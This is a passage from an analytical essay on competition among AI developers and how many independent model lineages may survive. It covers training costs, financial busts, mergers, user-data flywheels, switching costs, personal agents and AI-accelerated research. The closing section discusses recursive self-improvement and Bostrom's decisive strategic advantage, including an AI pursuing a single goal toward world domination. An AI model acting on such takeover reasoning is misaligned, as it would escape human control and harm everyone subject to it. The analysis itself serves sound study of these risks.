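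Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was considerably better than the original GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so the first company's line would soon stop protecting it from competitors.

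They also say that a follower can cheaply match the best model about six months later. Halving every eight months cuts the cost by only about 40 percent in six months, so followers must save the rest in other ways. They can adopt methods that the leader found by trial and error, and accept a slightly weaker model. They can also train on the leader's outputs, but then their models are not an entirely separate lineage.

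Cheap followers add lineages below the frontier but may reduce the number at the frontier. Once customers can get last year's capability for almost nothing, frontier developers can charge high prices only for work that needs this year's. If that work accounted for $100 billion of the $400 billion in the example, and F stayed at $25 billion, the frontier could support two firms instead of four. There would also be several weaker lineages, but they would be a useful hedge against mistaken values only if people trusted them with important work.

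### What a financial bust would do

Investors pay part of the cost of training, so the number of lineages depends on how long they are willing to keep paying. By late November 2026, people in Silicon Valley and the White House were asking what would happen if the AI boom ended, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

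Railway construction reached nearly 5 percent of American GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts that stronger owners took over weaker lines after the Panic of 1873, and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. It describes similar consolidation after the electricity bust of the 1930s and the telecoms bust of the early 2000s. The railway consolidation took about three decades and spanned further booms and busts, so it is weak evidence about what a single crash would do. Several large carriers survived the telecoms bust.

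Kshirsagar thinks newcomers would have a harder time after an AI bust than after the railway and fibre-optic busts. Railway track lasted for decades, and much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s is still in use, but he gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years. A newcomer that bought a bankrupt company's data centre would have to use old chips to compete against firms that could afford new ones. He expects only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to have enough cash to keep replacing theirs. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, is more hopeful about the leftover infrastructure, which he thinks utilities and infrastructure funds could buy cheaply. These owners could rent computing power to any developer. Even if the chips were too old for frontier training, a developer behind the frontier could use them, and the buildings and power connections would last much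 longer.

A general fall in spending doesn't by itself imply fewer firms. A bust would reduce S, but it would probably also make chips and researchers cheaper, and if S and F both halved, the formula would give the same number. Wheeler's conclusion depends on some developers having better access to money than others, which seems likely. Google can pay for training with profits from its other businesses, whereas, according to Ramzanali, OpenAI in early 2026 did not expect positive cash flow until 2030 and Anthropic did not expect a profit before 2029. If both failed, two of the few frontier lineages would be at risk.

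The number of firms could fall much further than the number of lineages. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese summary of an essay by the investor Ruchir Sharma, describes a shake-out among some 70,000 AI start-ups that would leave few survivors. Most such start-ups build products on other companies' models, so thousands could close without ending a lineage.

A lineage can also disappear while its developer survives. In 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising investment requirements were an important reason for these deals, so the process they describe can happen without a crash. Inflection's weights still existed afterwards, but most of the people who would have trained a successor model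 worked for Microsoft.

### Remedies and the number of lineages

Merger control is the most direct way to stop a large developer from buying a rival. Korinek and Vipra want antitrust authorities to have stronger powers to block these purchases in advance, partly because a buyer can absorb trade secrets before a court undoes the deal. They also want authorities to examine investments and exclusive contracts that give a large company influence without a formal merger. In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler (2026) likewise argue that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets.

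Blocking a merger preserves a lineage if the smaller developer can pay for its own training. If it can't, it may just go bankrupt instead of being sold. A competition authority could instead approve the sale on condition that the buyer publish the smaller firm's weights, which would at least let others continue the lineage.

Public computing capacity lowers the fixed cost itself. Ramzanali proposes that after a crash the US government turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and continue to fund AI research. In the example with four firms, adding a fifth would leave each with $16 billion after running costs. For all five to break even, F would have to fall from $25 billion to $16 billion, so the government would have to provide each firm with $9 billion of computing power a year. If it helped only the newcomer, the other four would still have to pay $25 billion and would lose money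 until one of them left, which would bring the total back to four.

A public cloud adds lineages only if its users train their own base models. Many users would probably adapt existing models instead because that is much cheaper, which might add value systems but not lineages. Grants to non-profit developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, avoid part of the problem because these developers don't have to recover F from sales. However, their models may be too far behind the frontier to replace a lost commercial lineage.

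Other policies for natural monopolies could work against diversity. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, suggested that governments might need to regulate the leading developers like public utilities, requiring reasonable prices and equal access for customers. Customers of a single regulated supplier would be safe from overcharging but would still depend on one lineage. If several suppliers remained, a strict price cap could remove the margins that pay for their separate training runs. Goldstein and Salib oppose such controls because, they argue, some market power gives firms an incentive to innovate.

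Korinek and Vipra also discuss requiring developers to share research results. This would reduce the cost of catching up for everyone, including newcomers with no public funding. It might also lead more developers to use the same data and training methods, and the new lineages could then have much the same values as the existing ones.

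## User data, switching costs and network effects

Besides helping to pay for training, customers can strengthen a developer in three ways: their data may improve its model, they may find it hard to switch to a competitor, and their presence may make the service more useful to other people. These effects work differently and need different remedies, although writers often call all of them network effects.

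### Three different advantages

Craigslist, the American classified-ads site, has strong network effects and almost no switching costs. A seller could post on another site in minutes, but there would be little point unless the buyers moved too. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, notes that Craigslist earned about $660 million in 2021 with only 50 employees. An accountant has the opposite advantage. A new accountant would have to learn a client's affairs from the beginning, which discourages the client from leaving, but the client doesn't care how many other clients the firm has.

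Network effects can be direct or indirect, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains. A messaging service has direct effects because it becomes more useful as more of your friends join. A phone operating system has indirect effects because its users attract developers, whose apps attract more users. A chatbot has little direct effect, since it can help you write a letter whether or not your friends use it. Indirect effects are more plausible, because people write tutorials and plug-ins for the most popular models. In 2023, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* judged all such effects minor compared with the economies of scale in supplying models. AI may even weaken some older network effects. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that agents can cheaply produce the listings and content that a marketplace's users once took years to build up.

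Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways a product can learn from user data. Learning *across* users, as when Google Maps uses every driver's location to predict traffic, improves the product for everybody. Learning *within* one user, as when a smart thermostat learns what temperature its owner likes, creates a switching cost that grows over time, because a rival's thermostat would have to learn those preferences from scratch.

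A lead based on data is easier to attack than one based on a network, partly because a model trained on its users' feedback would work as well as before if they all left, while a messaging service would be worthless. A rival needs equally good data, or a better way of learning from less, but it doesn't need everyone to switch at once. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright conclude that network effects from data are usually weaker than the standard kind and less likely to cause lock-in. Their earlier paper identifies an exception for products that learn both from each individual user and from all users together. People who expect to become tied to such a product have a reason to pick the one they think others will choose, since those users will keep improving it.

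### The data flywheel

In a data flywheel, people use a model, their use produces data, the developer trains on the data, and the better model attracts more people. A weakness in any of these steps limits the whole loop.

The first difficulty is getting a useful signal. When someone searching the web skips two results and clicks on the third, the search company gets feedback without paying for it. But a person who closes a chatbot window may have got a good answer or given up. Hagiu lists some clearer signals that chatbot makers collect, such as thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers and users' edits to responses. He adds that fully automatic feedback loops are very rare, so a developer usually has to pay for data cleaning and often for human reviewers. Developers also can't use everything they collect. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) note in *Competition in Generative AI* that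 AI companies generally don't train on their business customers' data, so a large corporate contract may bring in revenue without adding much training data.

Another difficulty is that user data has diminishing returns. Suppose a developer asks users to vote on which of two styles of answer they prefer. With 10,000 votes, the typical sampling error is about 0.5 percentage points. A million votes would reduce it to 0.05 points, but by then the developer has long known which style to use. Additional data stays useful for longer when requests are rare. If a request comes up once in a million, a developer that has handled 10 million requests has seen it about 10 times, while one that has handled a billion has seen it about 1,000 times.

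Search engines provide the best measurements of how user data affects quality. *How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* describes an experiment that varied the amount of data a small search engine used while keeping its algorithm fixed. The small engine was already about as good as Google for some types of query. The overall difference in quality came from rare queries, and more data on those improved the small engine's results. Rare queries together made up 74 percent of the traffic, so the extra data was still useful despite diminishing returns on common queries.

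Better search results may still not win many users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's search logs to estimate what would happen if Google had to share its click and query data with Microsoft, and concluded that the effect on market shares might be limited. The two findings are compatible, because Microsoft already had far more data than a small search engine, and people who never try Bing won't notice that it has improved. Language models probably also depend less on user data than search engines do, because pre-training lets them answer questions that no user has asked before.

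A small lead in data can grow under competition, even if returns to data diminish and the lead's direct effect on quality is modest. *Competing Bandits* (2020) studies firms that must experiment on their customers to find out what works. Experiments make the service slightly worse for a while. A monopolist can accept that, but a firm with rivals may lose users, which leaves it with less data to learn from and makes it fall further behind.

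### How much protection a data lead gives

Hagiu and Wright work out how good a newcomer must be to overcome an incumbent's data. In their model, two firms compete on price for all the customers in each period. Each product has a basic value, s, plus a learned value, f(N), which depends on the number of periods, N, in which the firm has already served customers. The entrant wins if

s_E − s_I ≥ L_I − L_E, where L = (1 − δ) Σ δᵗ f(N + t)

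L is the average learned value that a firm would offer if it won every period from now on. The sum covers all future periods t, and the discount factor δ, which is below 1, gives later periods less weight.

Suppose each period of customers adds 1 unit of value until learning stops at 10 units, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. L, the discounted average of the value from learning, is 10 for an incumbent that has finished learning and about 5.9 for an entrant starting from nothing. The entrant begins 10 units behind, but its basic product needs to be only 4.1 units better, because it can sell below cost at first and recover the money later. If learning continued for 100 periods, an incumbent with the same 10-unit lead would keep improving as fast as the entrant, so the entrant's basic product would need to be 10 units better. User data therefore protect a leader most when returns diminish slowly.

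The model makes survival easier for newcomers than it is in practice, because a firm in the model that loses every customer pays nothing to stay in the market. A frontier developer without customers still has to pay for its next training run.

### When equal developers stop being equal

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, ask when the flywheel would turn several equal developers into a monopoly. They describe a developer's stock of useful data, D, with the equation

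dD/dt = ηQ − μD

Q is the amount of use a developer's model gets, η is the useful data the developer extracts from each unit of use, and μ is the rate at which old data lose value. The developer's share of use rises with its model's capability, which grows with data and computing power.

Zhang and Zhang then give one developer a tiny lead over the average. Call its percentage lead in capability x and its percentage lead in data z. A feedback matrix describes how quickly each lead changes:

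| | Effect of x | Effect of z |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of x | −a | +b |
| Rate of change of z | +c | −μ |

The negative entries make each lead fade on its own. The positive entries link the two leads, because more data make a better model (b) and a better model attracts users who supply more data (c). Both leads fade if b × c is less than a × μ, but they reinforce each other and grow if it is greater.

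Zhang and Zhang conclude that whether one developer takes over the market depends on the ratio η/μ. In their simulations, four developers stayed roughly equal when the ratio was below about 1.5, and one took the whole market when it was higher. They describe their baseline as stable because its ratio is 1.2.

Their own formula doesn't support that description. It makes an equal market unstable if

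(ηQ / μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

The terms, with the baseline values, are:

- θ(1 − 1/N) is the percentage gain in users from a 1 percent gain in capability. With θ at 2.5 and four developers, it is 1.875.
- γ(1 − α) is the percentage gain in capability from 1 percent more data. With γ at 1.3 and α at 0.35, it is 0.845.
- δ₂ is a penalty for falling behind the leader, set at 0.6.

In a steady state, new data replace the old, so ηQ equals μD and the first factor is 1. The left-hand side is 1 × 1.875 × 0.845, or about 1.58, far above 0.6, so the baseline market is unstable by the paper's own condition. The ratio η/μ also drops out of the condition, so it can't determine the threshold. The appendix repeats the mistake, because η and μ cancel in its equation for the threshold but reappear in the solution. The cancellation makes sense because a higher η gives every developer proportionally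 more data and leaves nobody further ahead.

Zhang and Zhang also treat the penalty δ₂ inconsistently. They define it as the extra speed at which a lagging model loses value, which should widen a gap, but in their formula it closes gaps. When they removed it from their simulation, the market became stable, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts. The simulated model presumably differs from the published equations. For example, one depreciation coefficient is about 2.8 in the calibration and 1.5 in a later check.

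A simpler version of their argument still holds. On the baseline numbers, a model that becomes 1 percent better gains 1.875 percent more users and eventually 1.875 percent more data, which makes it another 1.58 percent better, a larger gain than the first. If prices and computing power stay fixed and lagging models lose value no faster than leading ones, a lead grows when the ratio of the second gain to the first is above 1, which is also the critical power in the urn models discussed earlier.

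Whether AI is above that line depends mostly on the 0.845, which Zhang and Zhang calculated rather than measured from user data. They multiplied an assumed 1.3 for increasing returns by the 65 percent of inputs that they attribute to data and algorithms together. User feedback is only part of that 65 percent. If customers are as sensitive to quality as the paper assumes, the market tips only when 1 percent more user data improves a model by more than 0.53 percent. If the true improvement were 0.1 percent, a 1 percent lead in user data would generate a further lead of less than 0.2 percent and would soon fade. The search evidence suggests that an improvement above 0.53 percent is unlikely for common requests, but it doesn't rule out a higher figure for difficult specialist work.

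### Businesses that learn one model's habits

A company that builds a product on someone else's model also learns where the model fails, which instructions work and how to test it. Much of that knowledge may be useless with another model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this ties a company to its supplier and how the supplier might respond.

In their model, an AI developer first chooses a fee and a degree of openness, meaning how much documentation, tooling and access it provides. Openness makes its model easier to adapt now. It also helps the customer adapt a rival's model later, because some of the same tools work with both. The customer then uses the model and learns from it. When a rival arrives with a model of equal basic quality, and both charge the same low fee, the customer stays if

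k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

Here Q₁ is how much the customer has used the first model, k is how much it learns from each unit of use, and η₁ is the first developer's openness (not Zhang and Zhang's η). The customer stays if its experience with the first model saves at least as much work as the public tools save with the new one.

Stronger learning doesn't simply make the developer more open or more closed. Using one of the paper's sets of example values, the developer's most profitable choices are:

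| Learning, k | First fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Customer's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | High | 1.5 | Rival's |
| 0.20 | High | 0.33 | Same developer's |
| 0.26 | Low | 1.41 | Same developer's |

When learning is weak, the developer expects to lose the customer and charges as much as it can. When learning is moderate, it can keep the customer by withholding tools that would help a rival. When learning is strong, it cuts its fee to encourage use, because the experience gained from that use will keep the customer even if the developer is fairly open.

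Xu and colleagues keep the models' basic quality equal, so their result applies to choices between similar models. Switching to a rival that could do twice as much work would probably be worth a few weeks of re-engineering. They also find that customers are harder to keep when their experience carries over to other models. A company can build experience that carries over by using several models from the start, as the coding tool Cursor does.

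### What paying consumers do

Consumers seem to be much less attached to their AI providers. Egan and colleagues analysed credit and debit card records covering 174 million US consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. They identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and followed each person's subscriptions over time. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, explains that the main analysis covers only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, because the data are then more likely to include their main card. This leaves 82 million consumers.

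In April 2026, 2.9 percent of them paid for at least one of the four services, and nearly all of these subscribers were on plans costing $30 a month or less. Providers retained between 20 and 45 percent of their subscribers annually, which at a steady rate means losing 6 to 13 percent every month. Switching between providers increased around major model releases. Many people paid for more than one service at once, which economists call *multihoming*, but this became less common as each provider's models became able to do more.

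Egan and colleagues built a statistical model of demand to test whether people pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because they like AI in general or because each service makes the other more useful. The model uses changes in each person's subscriptions over time. They found that people differ a great deal in how much they value AI in general but much less in which provider they prefer. Consumers are also very sensitive to price, and they increasingly treat the services as close substitutes, so a second subscription adds less for someone who already has one.

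Low retention doesn't prove that people are moving to rivals, because some subscribers stop paying for AI altogether or return to a free plan. Other data also suggest a more stable market. PNC Bank found that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier", according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, though retention could still be low. The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business describes a study of app-store data for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches coincided with growth in the whole category and seemed to take few users from rivals. However, a fast-growing market can hide a lot of switching, and app-store figures include people who pay nothing.

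Low switching costs help a new lineage find customers, but they don't necessarily help several lineages survive. If people move as soon as a better model appears, a developer that falls slightly behind can lose its customers quickly. In the flywheel calculation, low switching costs raise the number of users that a 1 percent lead attracts. Higher switching costs protect a leader from newcomers, but they also give a struggling developer time to catch up.

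The card data are also some evidence against a strong flywheel. In April 2026, almost five times as many consumers paid OpenAI as paid Anthropic (2.4 percent versus 0.5 percent). Yet Egan and colleagues report that the leading models' capabilities had converged, whereas OpenAI's models should have been gaining a lead if paying consumers' data were decisive. This evidence is only suggestive, since Anthropic earns about 80 percent of its revenue outside the consumer market and may learn from other sources.

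Records of consumer card payments don't cover business contracts, where the costs of retraining staff and rebuilding software are likely to be much higher. They also leave out free users, who far outnumber subscribers and may supply more of the user data. They contain little evidence about AI agents because they end just before the large developers began selling personal agents to the general public.

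### Personal agents

Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents that can shop, book and send messages on a person's behalf. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, fears that people will become locked into one or a few of them. The fear is reasonable, because an agent becomes more useful to each user as it learns about them, and it can learn about nearly every part of their life. Suppose a woman spends ten hours over a year correcting her agent's mistakes about her diet, family and work. If she values her time at $30 an hour, a rival must offer her $300 of extra benefit before she will repeat that work. That is more than the $240 she would pay for a year's subscription at $20 a month.

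But a user may find it easier to move an agent's memory than to change her own habits. Much of that memory could be a few pages of text that she asks the old agent to write and a different model can read. A good new agent might also work out most of her preferences from her old emails. Learning about one person also has diminishing returns, since an agent that already knows she is allergic to nuts gains nothing from hearing it again.

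Access to accounts is harder to replace, especially when the agent's maker owns them. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that could supply data to the companies' assistants or steer people towards them. Google already connects its Gemini assistant to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and Lisa (2026) suggests in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* that such integration may be the key to keeping customers. A rival agent could be just as clever and remember just as much, but still be of little use if Google refused to let it read its user's email. Lock-in is therefore much more plausible for agents from companies that control email, calendars and operating systems than for those from independent developers.

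A company that runs an agent can replace the underlying model, perhaps with one from another developer, while keeping a customer's memory and permissions in place. Customers can therefore be tied to an agent without being tied to a lineage. Agent lock-in could leave few firms in direct contact with users but several lineages supplying the models. It could also leave many agent companies relying on one lineage, if they all chose the same model.

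### Data sharing and portability

If the flywheel is the problem, regulators could make developers share what they learn from users. Zhang and Zhang recommend this on the grounds that it would lower η, but lowering η for everyone would achieve nothing, since η cancels out. Sharing would work because it would make each developer's data depend less on its own share of users. Suppose four developers each have 25 percent of the users, and each gives every other developer a copy of half its data. Each then has its own 25 units plus half of the other 75, or 62.5 in total. If one gains 1 percent more users at its rivals' expense, its own data rise by 0.25 units but it receives 0.125 fewer from them, so its total rises by only 0.2 percent, compared with 1 percent without sharing. On the baseline numbers, the 1.58 would fall to about 0.32, well below the tipping point, provided that other developers'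 data are as useful as one's own.

In the US case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department proposed making Google share data with rivals for ten years (Tech Brew, 2025). The researchers who ran the experiment with the small search engine concluded that data sharing is necessary but not sufficient for more competition in search.

Hagiu and Wright warn that a data-sharing rule can also make firms compete less. In the earlier example, an entrant whose basic product is 6 units better would win immediately by selling below cost. If it knows it will get the incumbent's data for free after one period, it has no reason to sell below cost now, so the incumbent can charge more in the meantime. By their formula, such a rule helps consumers if the entrant's advantage is below about 4.1 units and hurts them if it is between about 4.1 and 10. Their model has one winner in every period with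 or without sharing, so the rule affects which lineage survives but not how many do.

Firms might sometimes share data voluntarily. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which focuses on robotics, compares firms that learn only from their own machines with firms that pool what they learn. Whether pooling lasts depends largely on how long extra experience remains useful, and competition can give firms a reason not to pool their data even when pooling would be better for society.

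A rule that made developers share user data could also make their models' lineages and values more alike, even if it kept four firms in business. A chatbot's logs contain its answers as well as its users' questions, and a rival model trained on those answers is partly descended from it. Removing the answers would avoid this, but it would make users' ratings nearly meaningless because nobody could tell what was being rated. Training on the same ratings would also push developers' models towards the same tastes.

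Other openness requirements can also backfire. In Xu and colleagues' model, when learning is strong, a developer charges a low fee because it expects to keep its customers. If the law requires full openness, the developer can no longer keep them, so it raises the fee, and customers may adapt its AI model less and use it less. This problem can disappear when customers' experience carries over to other models.

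Data portability lets each person take only their own saved memory and settings to a new provider. This reduces switching costs without pooling user data, which would give every developer the same training data. Lawmakers would have to decide which data belongs to the user because, as Hagiu observes, an activity log also contains the provider's information. For agents, portability would also have to cover access to accounts, so that a company that owns an email service couldn't reserve it for its own assistant.

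People may not consider switching even when they are free to. In a field experiment on search engines, Allcott and colleagues found that requiring people to choose one barely increased Bing's share. Paying Google users to try Bing improved their opinion of it, and many wanted to keep using it. When the researchers changed users' default to Bing, many also stayed, apparently out of inattention. For AI agents, a free trial of a rival already loaded with the user's stored memory might do more for competition than letting users export that memory.

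## AI systems that speed up AI research

The strongest argument that competition in AI will end with a single winner is that AI can speed up AI research. When a developer's own models do much of its research, each better model speeds up work on the next, so a developer that starts slightly ahead could pull away from its rivals. Unlike the advantages a leader gets from revenue and user data, this one doesn't depend on having customers.

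In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company has not reached this point, although its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025.

### A race between two developers

Let C be the capability of a developer's best model, and suppose it grows according to

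dC/dt = kCᵇ

where k is a constant and b is the strength of the feedback. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to C to the power b − 1. If two developers follow this equation and one is ahead, b determines what happens to the ratio between them:

- If b is below 1, the leader grows more slowly in percentage terms and the ratio shrinks. When b is 0.5 and both start from nothing, a leader with a six-month head start is 4 times ahead after one year but only 1.2 times ahead after five.
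- If b is exactly 1, both grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio stays fixed.
- If b is above 1, the leader grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio rises.

When b is 2, capability reaches infinity at a definite date, and C is proportional to 1/τ when τ months remain before that date. A follower six months behind has τ + 6 months left on its own curve, so the leader has (τ + 6)/τ times the follower's capability. That ratio is 1.5 when the leader has 12 months left and 7 when it has one month left. The lag stays at six months, but the leader's capability grows by a far larger factor in later six-month periods than in earlier ones.

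Some of what the leader learns will reach the follower through departing employees, published papers and the products themselves. If L is the leader's capability and F the follower's, we can add a leak to the follower's equation:

dF/dt = kF² + m(L − F)

Here m is the fraction of the gap that leaks each month. Starting from the same 1.5, the ratio changes as follows:

| Months left on the leader's curve | No leak | 2% a month | 10% a month |
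|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

The ratio shrinks as long as m is larger than the follower's own monthly growth rate. That rate starts at about 5.6 percent, so a 10 percent leak narrows the gap at first. Once the follower's own research adds more than 10 percent a month, the leader's research speeds up too quickly for the leak to offset, and the gap widens again. Even so, the 10 percent leak cuts the follower's final lag from six months to just over one.

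No real developer will reach infinite capability. If growth stops at the level the leader reaches one month before its capability would become infinite, a follower that gains nothing from leaks will be at a seventh of that level, but will catch up six months later. The lead then becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to secure a lasting advantage, such as control of most of the world's chips. If the level at which growth stops instead depends on how many chips each developer has, the developer with more chips stays ahead, largely regardless of b.

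### Experiments and harder discoveries

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and each discovery tends to be harder than the last. Suppose the percentage growth rate of C is proportional to

(research labour)ᵃ × (computing power for experiments)¹⁻ᵃ / Cʰ

where a is the importance of labour relative to experiments and h is how quickly discoveries get harder. If AI does the research, labour grows in proportion to C. If the computing power for experiments is fixed, the feedback exponent is then

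b = 1 + a − h

With h at 0.8, b is 1.2 and the leader pulls away if only labour matters (a = 1), but b is 0.7 and the leader loses ground if labour and experiments matter equally (a = 0.5). Whether the leader pulls away can therefore depend entirely on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Tasks that AI does badly have a similar effect. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It adds that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

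### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, staffing, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

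METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

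The doubling alone doesn't determine b, which also depends on how much capability rose and on the scale used to measure it. If capability rose tenfold between the two periods, and this doubled its percentage growth rate, b would be 1 + log 2/log 10, or 1.3. With a speed-up of 1.1 it would be 1.04, and with 2.9 it would be 1.46. But the tenfold rise is only a guess. METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has no natural zero, so "ten times as capable" can't be calculated from it. If the score rises by the same number of points each year, b is 0 if capability is the score itself, but 1 if each extra point represents the same percentage gain in capability.

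The doubling might also be a one-off gain from good coding agents, which could add little more after that. Two periods are too few to distinguish this from feedback that keeps getting stronger.

The speed-up in researchers' work must be much larger than the speed-up in progress, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

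1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. To double overall progress without extra compute, methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the necessary increase may be about 10 times.

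Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times, which fits. A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller one. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher there said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If a team with the agents and 60 percent of its people is as productive as a full team without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. The two companies may differ, and OpenAI's researchers may have assumed that they could fall back on older agents. Still, with estimates this far apart, self-reports are poor evidence of how strong the feedback is.

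### Anthropic's filing and OpenAI's task figures

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, a developer meets it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. In a statement quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

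METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) goes further in one respect, finding it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold. But all of these judgments are about whether progress has passed a certain speed. The exponent b describes how much the speed changes with each improvement in the models, and a company could pass the threshold with b above or below 1.

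OpenAI measured how often its agents finish the work that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its November estimates for tasks completed without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise in success rates may not be due only to better agents.

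A higher success rate speeds up research only if the tasks were slowing it down. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced, and people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour band. Epoch AI, an outside group, found similar growth among 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex software. On 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, these contributors produced more than an unaided engineer could have done in 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

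These measurements also don't show whether one developer is pulling away from the others. If AI doubles the pace of research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, neither gains on the other, but both gain on developers with weaker models. The number of frontier lineages could then fall from six to two and stop there.

### One winner or shared progress

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a single winner in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Whether anyone gets one depends mainly on how long an AI take-off lasts compared with the gap between the leading projects. If it lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together. Bostrom thought a take-off of months or years could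 lead to either outcome.

A large lead brings dominance only if its holder uses it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. Bostrom argued, however, that much of what restrains a human government, such as caution and internal disagreement, might not restrain an AI system pursuing a single goal.

Forethought's researchers have studied what would happen if AI fully automated AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. They call the possible result a *software intelligence explosion*. Its likelihood depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. When labour is the only input that matters, b equals 2 − 1/r, so this is the same as b being above 1. The researchers' central guess for r is about 1.2, which makes b about 1.17.

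Growth therefore accelerates much faster in the example with b = 2 than in Forethought's central case. The leader in that example was growing at about 8 percent a month with a year left. At the same growth rate and a b of 1.17, it would have six years left, which gives rivals and governments much more time to respond. Forethought's researchers still put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten at about 20 percent.

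Robin Hanson opposed the single-winner view in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small improvements made in different places, which people then copy, sell or combine. One project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined to leave it behind. Farming and industry both sped up economic growth enormously, and neither let one small group take over the world. In the growth equation, he expects m to be large and the leader to gain much of its progress from others.

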